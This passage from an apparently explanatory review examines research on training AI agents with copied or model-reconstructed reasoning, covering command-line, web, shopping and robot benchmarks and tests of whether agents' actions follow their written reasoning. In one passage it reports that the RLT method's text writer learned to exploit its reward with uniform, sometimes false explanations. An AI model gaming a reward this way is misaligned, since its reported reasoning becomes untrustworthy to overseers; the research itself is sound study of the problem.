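On Terminal-Bench 2.1, reconstructed reasoning worked almost as well as the original. The 1.5-point difference is only four successes in 267 attempts, three at each of 89 tasks. Across all the tests, the student improved 68% as much with reconstructed reasoning as with the original. A student with 9 billion parameters improved 64% as much.

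GAIA was the exception, and both students scored lower on it than before training. Zhu and colleagues found that the students sometimes failed to submit a final answer, which they attribute to a bias in the reconstructed data. Training on the original reasoning raised the GAIA score, so the reconstruction had lost something useful or added something harmful.

In the run that kept the original reasoning in the trajectories, Zhu and colleagues applied the loss only to the actions. The student learned which action follows from DeepSeek's reasoning but wasn't trained to write reasoning like it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored about the same as the untrained model and 9 points below the student that was also trained on the reasoning. Both students had the same trajectories, so the difference comes from the loss mask. On Terminal-Bench 1.0, masking the reasoning cut the score from 28.75% to 10.00%.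 One possible cause is that the student writes its own reasoning when it is used, and that reasoning differs from the text it learned to act on. This doesn't explain why the two versions of the benchmark gave such different results.

All three rival methods left the student worse than the untrained model on every test, so bad reasoning can do more harm than no training at all. Zhu and colleagues give a different reason for each:

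- Trace Inversion completed fewer steps. Even the text that passed the check failed to help.
- VR selects text that makes the action easy to predict, but false text can do that too. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues show, explanations with arithmetic errors made the recorded action more predictable than the original reasoning did.
- RLT has the same problem and trains the writer to exploit it. Its rewards kept rising while its text became more uniform and it followed instructions less well.

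The comparison may be somewhat unfair to these methods, because Zhu and colleagues ran them themselves, on long trajectories. They gave RLT and VR the same computing budget for supervised training as their own model, but that budget would have covered only about a fifth as many examples if those methods didn't share the processing of repeated histories. More training helped CoT-Factory. On a 50-task subset, before any fact-checking, students scored 23.3% with a synthesis model trained on 10,000 steps and 31.3% with one trained on the full 70,724.

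Adding the structured check raised that score to 37.3%. Asking a language model whether the whole text was sound didn't help, and its answer for the same text varied between runs. Guidance brought the score to only 38.0%, so its main benefit was lower cost.

The student also learned more from varied explanations. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the synthesis model's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which made its wording more predictable, the student's score fell from 38.0% to 31.3%, even though over 99% of steps still passed the check.

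### Why training on actions alone did so badly

The student could already reason before training, but every example in this run went straight from an observation to an action. Training therefore probably taught it to stop reasoning before acting, which would explain the fall from 18.35% to 3.33%. Caccia and colleagues' web agent also stopped writing its reasoning as its performance collapsed. The student's fall is good evidence that this kind of training can destroy a useful skill, but it doesn't show that action traces are useless without reasoning, or how much a model that lacked the skill could learn from them.

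The traces also came from DeepSeek rather than people. DeepSeek may have worked out a plan or calculation in its reasoning and relied on it many steps later, so removing the reasoning can leave commands that depend on information the student can't see. People also rely on things they don't write down, but someone filling in a form usually has less to work out between clicks than a model writing a program. Zhu and colleagues suggest using their method on human recordings but didn't test it on any.

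Zhu and colleagues call this run preliminary and report only one score from it. The score may come from the 50-task subset, since 3.33% equals 5 successes in 150 attempts but doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 267. Even so, it is far below any other score they report for that benchmark.

Training on actions alone worked much better in other experiments. Liu and colleagues' model could also already reason before training, but copying actions made it much better at household tasks. Its score on science questions fell, so it may have lost some reasoning ability that the household tasks didn't need. Long command-line tasks probably need more of that ability.

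### Are these the person's own reasons?

Reconstructed reasoning is a plausible justification for an action, based on the recording. CoT-Factory's results suggest that this can be enough to train a good agent, since student models trained on the replacement text scored close to those trained on DeepSeek's own reasoning on most tests. However, the test was fairly favourable because the synthesis model had learned from another DeepSeek model, so its text may have resembled the original more than it would resemble a person's thoughts. Zhu and colleagues also compared the students' scores, which don't show how often the two versions gave the same reason for an action.

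For many steps, it hardly matters whether the reasoning added to the recording matches what the person actually thought. If the employee clicked the invoice out of habit, the explanation "the form requires proof of payment and the invoice is marked paid" is more useful for training the agent than the real reason.

It matters more when the employee acted on information outside the recording, such as a colleague's remark that the company accepts one hotel's booking confirmations. The synthesis model has to use what's on the screen to justify the click on the confirmation, so it might write that the confirmation shows the dates and total price. Both statements are true, and the checker could accept them. But an agent that learns this reasoning may attach confirmations from every hotel. The real reason would fail the check because nothing in the history supports it. An employee thinking aloud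 could have mentioned what the colleague said.

Mistakes cause a similar problem. If the employee attached the wrong file, a model that has to explain the click may invent a good reason for it. OpenCUA's reflector can catch some mistakes because its input includes the next screen. CoT-Factory's synthesis model and checker don't get later observations, so they could miss an error that only became visible afterwards.

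The source of the reasons also matters to anyone who reads the agent's reasoning to learn how employees make decisions, because reconstructed text isn't evidence of the employees' thinking. The text may still explain the agent's own actions, but that depends on whether the agent uses what it writes.

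## Do agents trained on reasoning do better on unfamiliar tasks?

In most controlled comparisons, agents that copy reasoning as well as actions do better on new tasks than agents that copy only actions. But the advantage ranges from less than one percentage point to more than twenty, and some agents did worse after either kind of training than before it. A fair comparison trains two agents from the same base model on the same recorded actions, teaches only one of them to write the reasoning as well, and tests both on tasks unlike those in training. Few experiments meet all these conditions. For computer-use agents, Ishmam and Marino's *TimeWarp* comes closest.

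### New goals on six versions of a website

TimeWarp's three websites imitate Wikipedia, BBC News and an online shop, and each has six versions with the same content but different designs. The oldest version of the encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and no tables of contents in its articles. Version 5 imitates current websites, with pop-up advertisements and search boxes hidden behind icons, for example. People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version, so the redesigns don't make the tasks harder for people.

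GPT-5 generated the training data with human help. For each goal, other models drafted a plan, and a person refined it while using one version of the site. GPT-5 then followed the plan on all six versions, writing its thinking, an updated plan, a memory note and an action at every step. Of 768 attempts, 757 succeeded and became training trajectories. Because each trajectory contains all four kinds of text, Ishmam and Marino could train several agents on the same attempts and change only what each one learned to write.

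The agents attempted 103 goals that were absent from training. A typical goal was to find an encyclopedia article, a news story and a product related to the Matrix films. The three models were Qwen-3 4B, Llama-3.1 8B, and a variant of Qwen-3 4B that its developers had trained to reason at length. The table gives average success across all six versions.

| What the agent learned to write | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Llama-3.1 8B |
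|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.4% | 28.8% | 0.7% |
| Actions, from version 6 only | 19.5% | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Actions, from all six versions | 18.5% | 12.6% | 0.3% |
| Actions and thinking, from all six | 27.4% | 23.7% | 23.6% |
| Actions, thinking, plans and notes, from all six | 37.7% | 27.4% | 27.0% |

With trajectories from all six versions, adding the thinking raised success by 9 to 23 points over copying actions alone. Adding plans and notes raised it by another 3 to 10 points.

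The averages combine very different results across tasks. For Qwen-3 4B, training on actions alone raised success on the news site from 25.3% to 34.9% but lowered it on the encyclopedia from 20.3% to 10.2%. The text helped most on goals that span several sites, raising success from 16.6% with actions alone to 49.8% with actions and all the text. On those goals, the text also serves as memory because the agent can no longer see the previous site, so better reasoning doesn't account for all of the benefit.

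A further set of runs with Qwen-3 4B, tested on version 6, separated the types of text:

| Text copied along with the actions | Success on version 6 |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Thinking | 25.9% |
| Notes | 25.2% |
| Plans | 29.5% |
| Thinking and notes | 30.7% |
| Thinking and plans | 32.4% |
| Notes and plans | 35.9% |
| All three | 38.5% |

Plans helped most. Thinking added only 2.6 points, both when added to actions alone and when the agent already had plans and notes. With 103 goals and three attempts at each, the standard error of each score is roughly 3 points, so either gain could be chance. But in the main comparison, adding thinking to actions raised the same model's score on version 6 from 16.5% to 32.7%. The two sets of runs therefore give different estimates of how much thinking adds by itself, though the full text scored best in both.

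### A model that was better off untrained

Training the thinking variant of Qwen-3 4B to copy actions cut its success rate from 28.8% to 12.6%. Training it to copy GPT-5's full text resulted in a rate of 27.4%, still slightly below the original. The student model in the CoT-Factory experiment had a similar collapse after training on actions alone.

Ishmam and Marino suggest two causes, though no experiment tested either. Imitating GPT-5's style may have constrained the way the model already reasoned. Training also used histories of at most 64,000 tokens, while the model's original training used up to 256,000. If the first explanation is right, a developer should avoid supplying reasoning to a model that already has its own, and instead reward it for reasoning that leads to good choices, as Liu and colleagues did with their judging stage.

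### Other differences between the agents

The test format probably exaggerates the harm from copying actions. The same prompt asked every agent for thinking, a plan, a note and an action, but agents trained only on actions had practised giving just a command. Llama's score of 0.3% looks more like a result of this mismatch than a measure of what actions can teach. Testing each agent in the format it trained on would show how much of the loss comes from the mismatch.

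GPT-5 also had information that the students never saw. The models that drafted the plans knew the correct answers, and a plan could end by stating what to report to the user. GPT-5 could therefore go straight to the right page for reasons that were not on the screen. Its text may include some of those reasons, which the students couldn't learn from its clicks alone. People who record a task don't usually know the answer in advance, so the results may overstate what reasoning would add to ordinary human recordings.

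### Reasoning and varied data

The main comparison tested new goals on website versions that the agents had trained on, except for the agents that copied actions from version 6 only. Ishmam and Marino also left out versions when training agents on GPT-5's full text. These are the results for Qwen-3 4B:

| Training data | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
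| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Reasoning didn't prevent overfitting. After training on version 1, the agent improved by one point on that version but lost about half its success rate on version 5. After training on five versions, it improved by an average of 11.4 points on those five and by 6.7 points on the sixth, so more than half of the gain carried over. The thinking variant gained 3.5 points on the five training versions but fell from 29.5% to 27.9% on the sixth.

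Qwen-3 4B needed both reasoning and variety in its training data to improve on the untrained model's 20.4%. Copying the full text from all six versions beat that score by 17 points. Copying only the actions from all six gave 18.5%, about the same as copying them from one. Copying the full text from a single version gave an average of 16.1% or 17.1% across the six versions, depending on which version supplied the data. Llama, a weaker model, benefited from the full text even without variety, reaching about 14% or 15% with the full text from one version, compared with 3.3% with only the actions from one version.

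Ishmam and Marino explain the value of variety with a formula. Suppose a developer trains on *k* versions drawn at random from all the designs that a website might have, with *M* examples from each. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{loss on a new version} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2kM}} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2k}}$$

where *B* is the largest possible loss on one example and |Θ| is the number of policies that training could produce. More examples from version 1 shrink the middle term but leave the last one unchanged. Going from one version to five cuts the last term by more than half. Like the formula that Rohatgi and colleagues restate, it is too loose to give a useful number for real networks, and it limits the copying loss rather than the failure rate. It does explain why more recordings of one expense portal may do little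 for an agent that has to use another.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from variety, because five versions also supplied about five times as many trajectories. A cleaner test would compare one version with five, using the same total number of trajectories.

### Real shoppers with reconstructed reasons

In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used actions that people took for their own purposes. Their data cover 31,865 shopping sessions by 3,526 Amazon customers who had agreed to data collection. The logs contained no reasons, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write one for each of the 230,965 actions. They gave it the page, the action, and examples from real shoppers who had thought aloud.

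The researchers fine-tuned each model twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and tested how well each version predicted the next action in sessions it had not seen. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the actual action exactly, including the words of any search. They also used an F1 score to measure how well each version predicted whether a session would end in a purchase. This score combines the share of predicted purchases that happened with the share of actual purchases that the model predicted.

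| Model | Next action, actions only | Next action, with reasoning | Purchase F1, actions only | Purchase F1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.7% | 17.3% | 26.9% | 33.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.2% | 15.8% | 18.0% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 15.8% | 4.7% | 34.0% |

Training on reasoning helped every model in the table, but it hardly affected how well the best one predicted individual actions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.25% before fine-tuning, so copying actions accounts for about 95% of its total improvement, compared with only half for Llama-3.2-3B.

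Unlike in TimeWarp, each model was tested in the format it had trained on, so a format mismatch can't explain these gains. However, only the model trained on reasoning received Claude's explanations of all the earlier actions in the session. Part of its advantage may come from a stronger model's guesses about what the shopper wanted.

The study also provides little evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because the test sessions were new but came from the same shop. The aim was to predict what customers do, including their typing errors and abandoned searches, rather than to complete a task. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on OPeRA, another set of shopping records, where reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 32.0% to 35.1%. That supports the result in a second dataset but doesn't test transfer from one kind of task to another.

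### Robots with and without reasoning

Robot researchers can create an unfamiliar task by putting a new object on the table or rewording an instruction. The systems discussed here are vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and an instruction into motor commands. Most learn by copying people who steer the robot remotely.

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) carried out the best-known early comparison in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They started with OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 60,000 human demonstrations. They then used other models to add reasoning to each recorded step. One described the scene, another located the objects, and a third wrote a plan and chose the current subtask. The reasoning also included the direction of the next movement and the gripper's position, taken partly from the robot's records. The agent learned to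 write all of this before each command.

The comparison system was OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations without the reasoning. Over 314 trials of each system, covering unfamiliar objects, instructions and spatial arrangements, the system trained with reasoning had a success rate 28 percentage points higher. The added reasoning text contained information from object detectors and a large language model, so the result shows the value of adding that knowledge through reasoning and doesn't isolate the value of the reasoning steps themselves.

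The robot in Lu, Zhang and colleagues' *Thinking VLA* (2026) first writes what should happen next, then generates an image of the expected result, and then writes how to get there. The researchers trained versions without some of these steps on five tasks and ran each version 20 times per task.

| Version | Hang a cup | Make breakfast | Assemble an equation | Average of all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
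| All parts | 90% | 70% | 90% | 85% |
| No text before the image | 90% | 55% | 80% | 79% |
| No text after the image | 90% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Image only | 90% | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| Short subtask description only | 90% | 45% | 50% | 69% |

The reasoning helped a lot on the two tasks with many steps but made no difference to hanging a cup. With 20 trials per task, the exact figures are uncertain, but 85 successes in 100 against 70 is unlikely to be chance. The robot had trained on all five tasks, though, so the experiment shows that reasoning helps with long tasks, not that it helps with unfamiliar ones. Even the simplest version wrote a subtask description, so the experiment didn't include a comparison with pure action copying.

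In the same experiment, the robot had trained on 25 datasets from many kinds of robot before learning the five tasks. Without this stage, its success rate on the equation task was 50 percentage points lower, a bigger drop than from removing any part of the reasoning. The stage taught both actions and reasoning, so the drop isn't due only to the missing action training.

*Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of the reasoning matters too. Its robot fills in three fields in a fixed order: the subtasks, the object locations and the gripper's path. The robot succeeded in 81.2% of simulated trials with all three fields, 66.7% without the object locations and 68.8% without the subtasks. A version that reasoned in free text scored 65.6%, lower than any version with a field missing. The free-text version did very well at picking up a spoon and a carrot, but it succeeded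 with an aubergine in 20.8% of trials, compared with 75.0% for the full system.

The full robot succeeded in 58.3% of trials with unfamiliar objects, compared with 36.2% for X-VLA, a strong system that acts without written reasoning. With reworded instructions, the two were almost level, at 68.1% and 66.3%. The systems also differ in design and training data, so this comparison is much weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning than removing one field at a time.

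### The effect of extra computation

Writing out reasoning gives a network more computation before it acts. Zawalski and colleagues' robot generated about 350 tokens per step, compared with 7 for OpenVLA. An agent could benefit from the extra computation even if the words meant nothing.

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested this along with two other explanations. Reasoning might help because learning to write it teaches the network to notice useful features, such as where an object is. It might also make the actions easier to learn, by breaking a hard prediction into simpler ones. The researchers trained several kinds of robot policy on the same demonstrations with the same amount of computing power:

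- One policy received empty "thinking tokens" in place of reasoning, in both training and use. Their number varied over the same range as the length of the real reasoning.
- Another saw the reasoning during training but didn't learn to write it. This tests whether reasoning helps as a temporary support for learning the actions.
- A third learned to write reasoning first and then learned to act, without writing any reasoning in use.
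- A fourth trained on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, and then acted without writing any.

In simulation, the empty tokens gave no improvement. The policy trained on the mixture succeeded on about 90% of the standard tasks, roughly the same as one that wrote full reasoning at every step. Learning to write reasoning first added 5.4% over plain action copying. Seeing the reasoning without learning to write it added less. So most of the benefit in simulation came from what the policy learned in training, and remained when the policy stopped writing reasoning.

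Results on a real robot were less favourable to dropping the reasoning, because full reasoning had the highest success rate. Both of the better shortcuts still beat action copying and ran about three times as fast as full reasoning. Learning to reason first worked better than the mixture on the robot, the reverse of the result in simulation.

The experiment makes extra computation an unlikely explanation for these robot results, but the computation may matter more for other agents. Chen and colleagues chose tasks that depend on recognising objects and understanding instructions. They cite theoretical work showing that a network of fixed size can solve some arithmetic problems only if it writes out intermediate steps, so an agent that has to add up twelve receipts may need to write out its steps.

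Training on a mixture also deals with the format mismatch that affects TimeWarp, because the policy has practised acting with and without reasoning. OpenCUA's agent, also trained on several formats, did almost as well when it wrote only actions. Both results suggest that a developer can get much of the benefit of reasoning data without making the deployed agent write at length. Lu, Huang and colleagues could not run this test on their shopping models, which always produced reasoning and action in separate turns.

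### Correct reasoning that teaches less

If the quality of the teacher's reasoning affects the student, a comparison that uses only one teacher could make training on reasoning look better or worse than it is. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers, using mathematics problems instead of agent tasks. The researchers had two strong models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, solve the same set of about 500,000 problems, and kept only solutions with the right answer. They trained four student models on each teacher's reasoning and tested them on five other sets of mathematics problems.

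| Student | Average score, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Average score, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Every student did better with gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, although the training loss was much higher, about 0.6 compared with 0.2 to 0.3. Neither longer training nor allowing longer answers closed the gap. A developer who chose the data with the lower loss would have chosen the worse teacher. Similarly, for Caccia and colleagues' web agents, better prediction of the training models' attempts didn't mean more success.

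The researchers attribute the difference to how the teachers explore. They used another model to label each step of the teachers' reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1's solutions, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% developed the current one. For gpt-oss-120b, the shares were 22.5% and 74.6%. DeepSeek-R1 also followed one new idea directly with another more often. Its students learned to do the same, and they sometimes returned to approaches they had already abandoned.

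Two experiments support this explanation. Deleting a random 10% of the steps from every solution hurt models trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions more than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, which suggests that more of DeepSeek-R1's steps were unnecessary. Li, Xi and colleagues also ranked DeepSeek-R1's solutions by how many of their steps contained words such as "perhaps" or "alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the fewest such steps raised its average score from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training it on the half with the most lowered the score to 56.2%. Removing the longest fifth of the solutions lowered the score to 54.5%, so length wasn't the problem.

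Filtering closed only about two fifths of the gap between the teachers for this student, so branching is at most part of the explanation. The finding also may not apply directly to agents. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so listing alternatives without following them up wastes effort. An agent on an unfamiliar expense portal often has to try things to find out how the software works, and OpenCUA's agents did better with reflective reasoning than with a shorter kind. The study does show that correct answers don't guarantee useful reasoning. In TimeWarp, all the reasoning came from GPT-5, and another teacher might have produced a larger or smaller advantage over copying actions.

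### The shortage of human reasoning

Models wrote the reasoning for all of these experiments, mainly because having people write it would have taken too much work. Zawalski and colleagues call human annotation the gold standard but impractical for their dataset of more than 2.5 million steps. In a small trial, Ishmam and Marino found that a person took almost two minutes to demonstrate a task and 27 seconds to refine a plan. They estimate that demonstrations would have taken several times longer if people had also written out the reasoning and notes.

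OPeRA is unusual because it includes shoppers' own explanations, but only 604 for 28,904 recorded actions, or about 2%. That is too few to train an agent on the reasoning behind every step, though a developer could use them to check how often a model's reconstruction of a shopper's reasoning matches what the shopper wrote.

A direct test would need recordings of people explaining each step as they worked. A developer could train one agent on the actions alone, a second on the actions and the person's explanations, and a third on the actions and a model's reconstruction of the reasoning, then test all three on software that none had seen. For the expense claim, this would show whether the employee's remark about a hotel on the approved list helps the agent on another company's portal, and whether a plausible reason supplied by a model helps just as much.

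## Does the agent use the reasoning it was trained to write?

Agents trained to copy reasoning usually score higher than agents trained only on actions, but the scores don't show whether the reasoning changes what an agent does. Suppose the expense agent writes that the form requires proof of payment and the invoice is marked paid, then clicks the invoice. The reasoning may have led to the click, or the agent may have settled on the invoice as soon as the upload window opened and would have clicked it whatever it wrote. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects what produced the action.

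### Two ways to lower the same loss

When an agent trains on reasoning, the action part of its loss is −log π(*a* | *h*, *r*), where *h* is the history and *r* is the recorded reasoning. The network can lower this loss by learning to act on *r*. But it also receives *h*, so it can also lower the loss by learning which actions usually follow which screens.

Suppose the network gives the invoice a probability of 0.95 from the screen alone. Treating the click as one token, the loss is then 0.05, so even perfect use of the reasoning could reduce it by only 0.05. If the probability were 0.5, the loss would be 0.69 and the reasoning could help far more. So as an agent gets better at guessing actions from familiar screens, training does less to make its actions depend on what it writes. Guessing from the screen can work well on the recordings and fail elsewhere, as relying on the brake light does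 in de Haan and colleagues' driving example.

In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this shortcut in agents trained on successful trajectories from GPT-5.4. The agents, mostly Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, worked in ALFWorld, in ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments) and on BFCL, a test of calling software functions.

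### Forcing an action and swapping the reasoning

At each step, Liu, Wang and colleagues compared two actions. The agent chose one after writing its reasoning. For the other, they began the agent's reply with the marker that opens an action, so it had to act without reasoning first. They call this second action a prompt action because it depends only on the prompt, here the whole history *h*. If training mainly made the reasoning more useful, the actions chosen after reasoning should have improved faster than the prompt actions.

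On held-out recordings, actions chosen with and without reasoning both matched the recorded action more often as training went on, and the gap between them stayed about the same. They also agreed with each other more often. In live runs on unseen tasks, agents that reasoned before acting did better throughout training, but their advantage didn't grow. When GPT-5.4 compared pairs of actions for the same situation, it picked the one chosen after reasoning about as often at each checkpoint. Its judgements matched people's in 93 of 100 cases.

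The researchers then replaced the agent's reasoning with a randomly chosen trace that supported a different action, cut the trace off at various points, and had the agent act. Later checkpoints kept the action they would have chosen without any reasoning more often than earlier ones did. Agents also kept that action more often on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, perhaps because their reasoning there was poorer and less able to correct a first guess.

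These results fit the earlier evidence that OpenCUA's agent and Chen, Belkhale and colleagues' simulated robots kept most of the benefit of reasoning data when they acted without writing any reasoning.

However, the tests don't prove that the agents' reasoning became less important. Any agent that improves will more often recognise the right action immediately. Ignoring swapped reasoning can also be good judgement. If the expense agent were given a random trace about attaching a boarding pass, and there was no boarding pass on the screen, it would be right to ignore the trace.

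Forcing an action also changes the format of the reply, which can affect the choice. *Why2Speak* found that removing the reasoning made a base model intervene almost every time. To separate the effects of format and content, it compared neutral filler with the first half of the real reasoning. The partial reasoning moved decisions modestly back towards those the model made with its full reasoning. The unfamiliar format may also explain part of the gap between the two kinds of action in Liu, Wang and colleagues' experiment.

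### Why training may favour the prompt

Liu, Wang and colleagues explain the shortcut by how attention works. To predict an action token at position *t*, each attention unit gives every earlier token *i* a weight $\alpha_{t,i}$, and the weights sum to one. It then adds up the information from those tokens, $v_i$, in proportion to the weights, which gives an output $o_t$. If $L_t$ is the loss on the action token, the training signal that reaches token *i* by this route is

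$$\nabla_{v_i} L_t = \alpha_{t,i}\,\nabla_{o_t} L_t$$

Here ∇ means the gradient, or how fast the loss changes as $v_i$ or $o_t$ changes. The gradient for $o_t$ is the same for every token *i*, so a token with twice the attention weight gets twice the signal. In these agents, nearly 80% of the attention during action generation went to the prompt, so the action loss should mostly strengthen the connection from prompt to action. This is consistent with a direct measurement, in which 73% to 85% of the training signal fell on prompt tokens, depending on the model and environment.

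These totals partly reflect length. If a prompt of 2,000 tokens gets 80% of the attention and 100 tokens of reasoning get the other 20%, each reasoning token gets five times as much as each prompt token. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose totals because they regard the length of agent prompts as part of the problem. They also argue that the prompt gets more attention than its length explains, since more than half of the most-attended positions are in the prompt. But that would happen by chance if the prompt makes up most of the tokens.

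Better evidence comes from tasks with short prompts. When the researchers trained models on mathematics, medical and science questions, the models' answers with and without reasoning didn't agree more often as training went on. These questions also differ from agent tasks in other ways, so prompt length may not be the only cause of the different result.

### Dropping the action loss on some examples

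If the action loss strengthens the shortcut, applying it less often should weaken the shortcut. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore trained on the reasoning but not the action in a random 30% of the training examples. In those examples they still trained on the marker that opens an action, so the agent learned when to stop reasoning and act. The other 70% of examples taught it which action to take.

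The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B on a scale from 0 to 1. It includes DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, and FRODO, an earlier DPO-based method for making answers depend on reasoning. In the DPO runs, the rejected response came from an unrelated prompt.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reasoning copying | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
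| Action loss dropped on 30% of examples | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| FRODO | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| DPO, with the reduced action loss | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues discuss these scores as evidence about unfamiliar tasks without labeling them that way. Their separate chart of results on unfamiliar tasks shows gains for most combinations of model and environment.

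They also used the method in reinforcement learning, where they dropped the action tokens from the update on 30% of the samples and left the rewards unchanged. These scores are explicitly for unfamiliar tasks:

| Model | Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Standard GRPO | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reduced action loss | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard GRPO | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
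| Qwen3-8B | Reduced action loss | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the scores rose by between 0 and 4 points.

The method also seemed to weaken the shortcut. Agents no longer became more resistant to swapped reasoning during training. The advantage of reasoning before acting generally grew in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, though not consistently on BFCL.

Most of the gains are small. Each score is an average of three runs, and Liu, Wang and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. Dropping the action loss on only 10% of examples raised the ALFWorld score to 0.61, about the same as dropping it on 70% (0.60). If the action loss caused the shortcut, dropping more of it should help more, at least until the agent no longer learned how to act. The benefit may come partly from something simpler, such as less memorisation of particular actions.

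Zhu and colleagues tried the opposite mask in their command-line experiment, training on the actions but not the reasoning, and lost most of the benefit of the data. Both experiments suggest that the agent learns more from the loss on the reasoning than from the loss on the action that follows.

### When actions do follow the reasoning

An agent can skip the reasoning only if it can work out the action without it. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a task where doing so is hard. An agent has to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Every few turns, the agent is told that one file's lock has switched, but not its new setting. No single message contains the current setting, but the agent can work it out from the full history.

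Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with about 2% with reasoning. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Mouseli and Moayedi then took 400 saved decisions per model and changed only the text before the command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, attempts on locked files | Qwen3.5-9B, attempts on locked files |
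|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| Dots, as many as there were reasoning tokens | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning written for another history | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| A correct table of the locks | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

The dots made hardly any difference, so the content of the reasoning matters. Even a correct table of the locks didn't work as well as reasoning, which also connects the facts to a decision.

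Another test swapped reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With the original reasoning, neither model moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered this choice in at most two pairs. When the lock had switched once before the decision, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but Qwen3.5-9B mostly didn't.

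This seems to contradict Liu, Wang and colleagues, but the tests differ in two ways. The swapped reasoning here was wrong about only one fact and otherwise fitted the situation, so it was much more believable than a random trace. The models also hadn't been fine-tuned on the task, so they couldn't have learned a shortcut from its recordings.

An agent can also depend on only the early part of its reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, find a key and reach a goal on a small grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. The choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text explicitly announced a decision, the choice had nearly always stopped changing before then, a median of 523 tokens earlier.

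The earlier reasoning still had a strong effect. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model part of its reasoning from a different situation, the model assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that reasoning had led to, and only 13% to 17% to its original choice. Adding one sentence in favour of its second choice always changed its decision when it was less than 70% confident, but only 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% confident.

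As models improve, they may need written reasoning for fewer tasks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Leaving out reasoning that the agent doesn't need

If some reasoning has no effect on the action, the agent can save time by not writing it. In *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers look for such reasoning in successful trajectories. Starting at the second step, they delete one step's reasoning and measure how probable the model finds the recorded action at that step and at every later one. Let $\ell_j$ be the average log-probability per token of action *j* before the deletion and $\tilde{\ell}_j$ the average after it. They accept the deletion at step *t* only if

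$$\ell_j - \tilde{\ell}_j \le 0.001 \quad \text{for every } j \ge t$$

This allows the probability of each action token to fall by about 0.1% on average. Accepted deletions stay in place during the test of the next step. The check takes much less computing than running the agent again because the model doesn't have to generate new actions.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the shortened trajectories, then used reinforcement learning, during which they repeated the check on the agent's own successful attempts. Where reasoning proved unnecessary, they stopped rewarding it and trained the agent to go straight to the action. The table compares this agent with one trained using standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

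| Benchmark | Success, standard | Success, shortened reasoning | Reasoning tokens, standard | Reasoning tokens, shortened | Steps without reasoning, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6% | 73.3% | 2,073 | 1,403 | 70% |
| WebShop | 52.0% | 53.4% | 2,702 | 535 | 56% |
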